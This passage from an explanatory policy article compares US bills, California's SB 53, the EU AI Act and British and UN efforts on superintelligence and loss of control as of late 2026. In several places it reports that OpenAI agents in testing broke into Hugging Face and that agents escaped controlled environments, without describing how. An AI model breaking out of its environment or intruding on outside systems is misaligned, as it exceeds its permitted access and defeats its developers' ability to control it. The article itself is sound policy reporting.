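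The Hawley–Blumenthal bill addresses superintelligence without banning it. It counts a system as superintelligent only if the system can also act on its own for long periods and could change itself in ways that escape human control, which excludes much of what the September summary covered. According to the text on Congress.wiki, if superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the Energy Department would propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation. The secretary would have 360 days to recommend a permanent framework. Supporters of a ban could fairly object that the government would start planning only once the danger was close. But officials would have a year of test results to show Congress, which the Sanders–Casar bill doesn't require anyone to collect before the pause begins.

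Jay Obernolte, a California Republican in the House, has circulated a gentler draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to his office's section-by-section summary, it would give CAISI a basis in law and define terms such as "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". The draft also covers catastrophic risk, treating it as a matter for Congress.

Some binding rules already exist. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, but it doesn't let the state stop a model. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage.

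The European Union's 2024 AI Act uses the same figure as Sanders and Casar for a different purpose. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a "systemic risk", and its developer must assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Act's preamble repeats the Bletchley phrase about unintended issues of control, and a code of practice from July 2025 lists loss of control as one of four risks that developers should always examine. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and can restrict or withdraw a model.

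The EU therefore has legal powers over loss of control that the US government lacks. But the duties apply to companies that place a model on the European market, so they probably wouldn't cover a model that an American company used only in its own laboratory. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

| Measure | What it applies to | What follows | Position in December 2026 |
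|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar bill | $10^{25}$ operations; superintelligence and its precursors | A pause, then charters; a permanent ban | In committee |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | $10^{26}$ operations | Government tests before deployment | Not law |
| Great American AI Act | Frontier models | A legal basis for CAISI; independent verification | Discussion draft |
| White House Accord | Companies that sign | Internal and external audits | Signed; voluntary |
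| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ operations | Published safety plans and incident reports | Law |
| EU AI Act | $10^{25}$ operations | Risk assessment, incident reports, fines | Law |

None of the measures that are law forbids anyone to build a superintelligence.

### Britain and the United Nations

In Britain the pressure has come mostly from members of Parliament, with help from ControlAI. By December 2025 more than 100 MPs and peers, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems. Their statement warned that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and reminded ministers that Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised to regulate the few companies developing the most powerful models. The government has still not passed such a law.

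Alex Sobel's bill of September 2026 goes much further than the manifesto did. A backbench MP's bill rarely becomes law unless ministers give it time in the Commons, but it makes a minister state the government's position. ControlAI has persuaded legislators one at a time and gained a large group of supporters more quickly than a mass movement might have, but this hasn't yet given the government a reason to fear losing votes.

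In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly dialogue between governments, neither of which can make binding rules. A month later more than 200 prominent people and organisations asked governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. That same week, Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

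A year later, technology executives themselves urged the UN to act on the same day that Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, Barrett (2026) reports in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. Altman and Amodei know that the UN can do very little without American consent. The United States and China can each veto any binding Security Council resolution, so the executives' appeal was really to those two governments.

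### Did public opinion move anyone?

American opinion doesn't explain when policy changed. Most Americans were worried about AI both in 2023, when governments warned of catastrophe at Bletchley, and in 2025, when governments dropped the subject in Paris and Washington. Officials took up the subject again in the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, while answers to most repeated poll questions barely changed. Early in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up AI oversight bills, citing agents escaping from controlled environments.

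Public opinion probably also mattered by making it safe for politicians to respond once something had happened. A senator who proposed a ban after the break-in could expect about two in three voters to approve when a pollster described it. Several possible candidates for president in 2028, including Maryland governor Wes Moore, rushed out AI plans that month, which suggests they expected voters to care about the subject.

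In July 2025, in the clearest case of Congress rejecting the industry's wishes, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Governors, parents' groups and musicians had campaigned against the ban, mostly over children's safety, consumer protection and copyright. The vote left states free to pass laws like SB 53, but it had little to do with superintelligence.

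The midterm elections of November 2026 were similarly ambiguous. Voters had their most direct say on AI through measures about data centres, and the arguments over those were mainly about electricity bills and noise. In March, Sanders had tried to connect data centres to AI's dangers with the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would halt construction until Congress passed a law protecting the public from those dangers. A town that rejects a data centre because of noise slows AI very slightly, unless the company builds elsewhere. But these votes don't show whether residents would support a ban on superintelligence, so politicians can't reliably claim a mandate for one.

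Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027. Sanders and Casar had said their bill should be a top priority if that happened, but it isn't one yet. The Associated Press found in early December that members of both parties were circulating AI bills but hadn't agreed on which ideas to put into a final law. The leading ideas were federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reports and transparency rules. Some members also wanted companies to keep a "kill switch" for stopping their systems. Members disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones and whether to create a Senate committee on AI.

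Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggests that Democrats fit their proposals to the White House's March 2026 legislative framework. The framework asks Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach people to use AI. The list doesn't include loss of control, so a compromise based on the framework could pass easily and still leave out what Coxon and Hubinger warned about.

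The political scientist John Kingdon distinguished between the subjects officials pay attention to and the much shorter list of those they are about to decide on. Superintelligence had clearly reached the first list by late 2026, and testing and reporting rules may be approaching the second, but the ban isn't close. Every unfinished bill lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs. It would then normally need 60 of 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and the signature of a president who has promised to encourage superintelligence. If he vetoed it, it would need two thirds of both houses.

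A narrower law is more likely to pass. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because states are passing their own laws. Companies that dislike following many different state rules may accept a federal law if it replaces them with a single standard. Amodei and Altman have asked for compulsory safety rules, and Narayanan and Kapoor support mandatory incident reports. Such a law would not stop anyone from building superintelligence, but if it also required reports of incidents in internal tests, the government would no longer have to rely on a company to disclose voluntarily that its agents had escaped.
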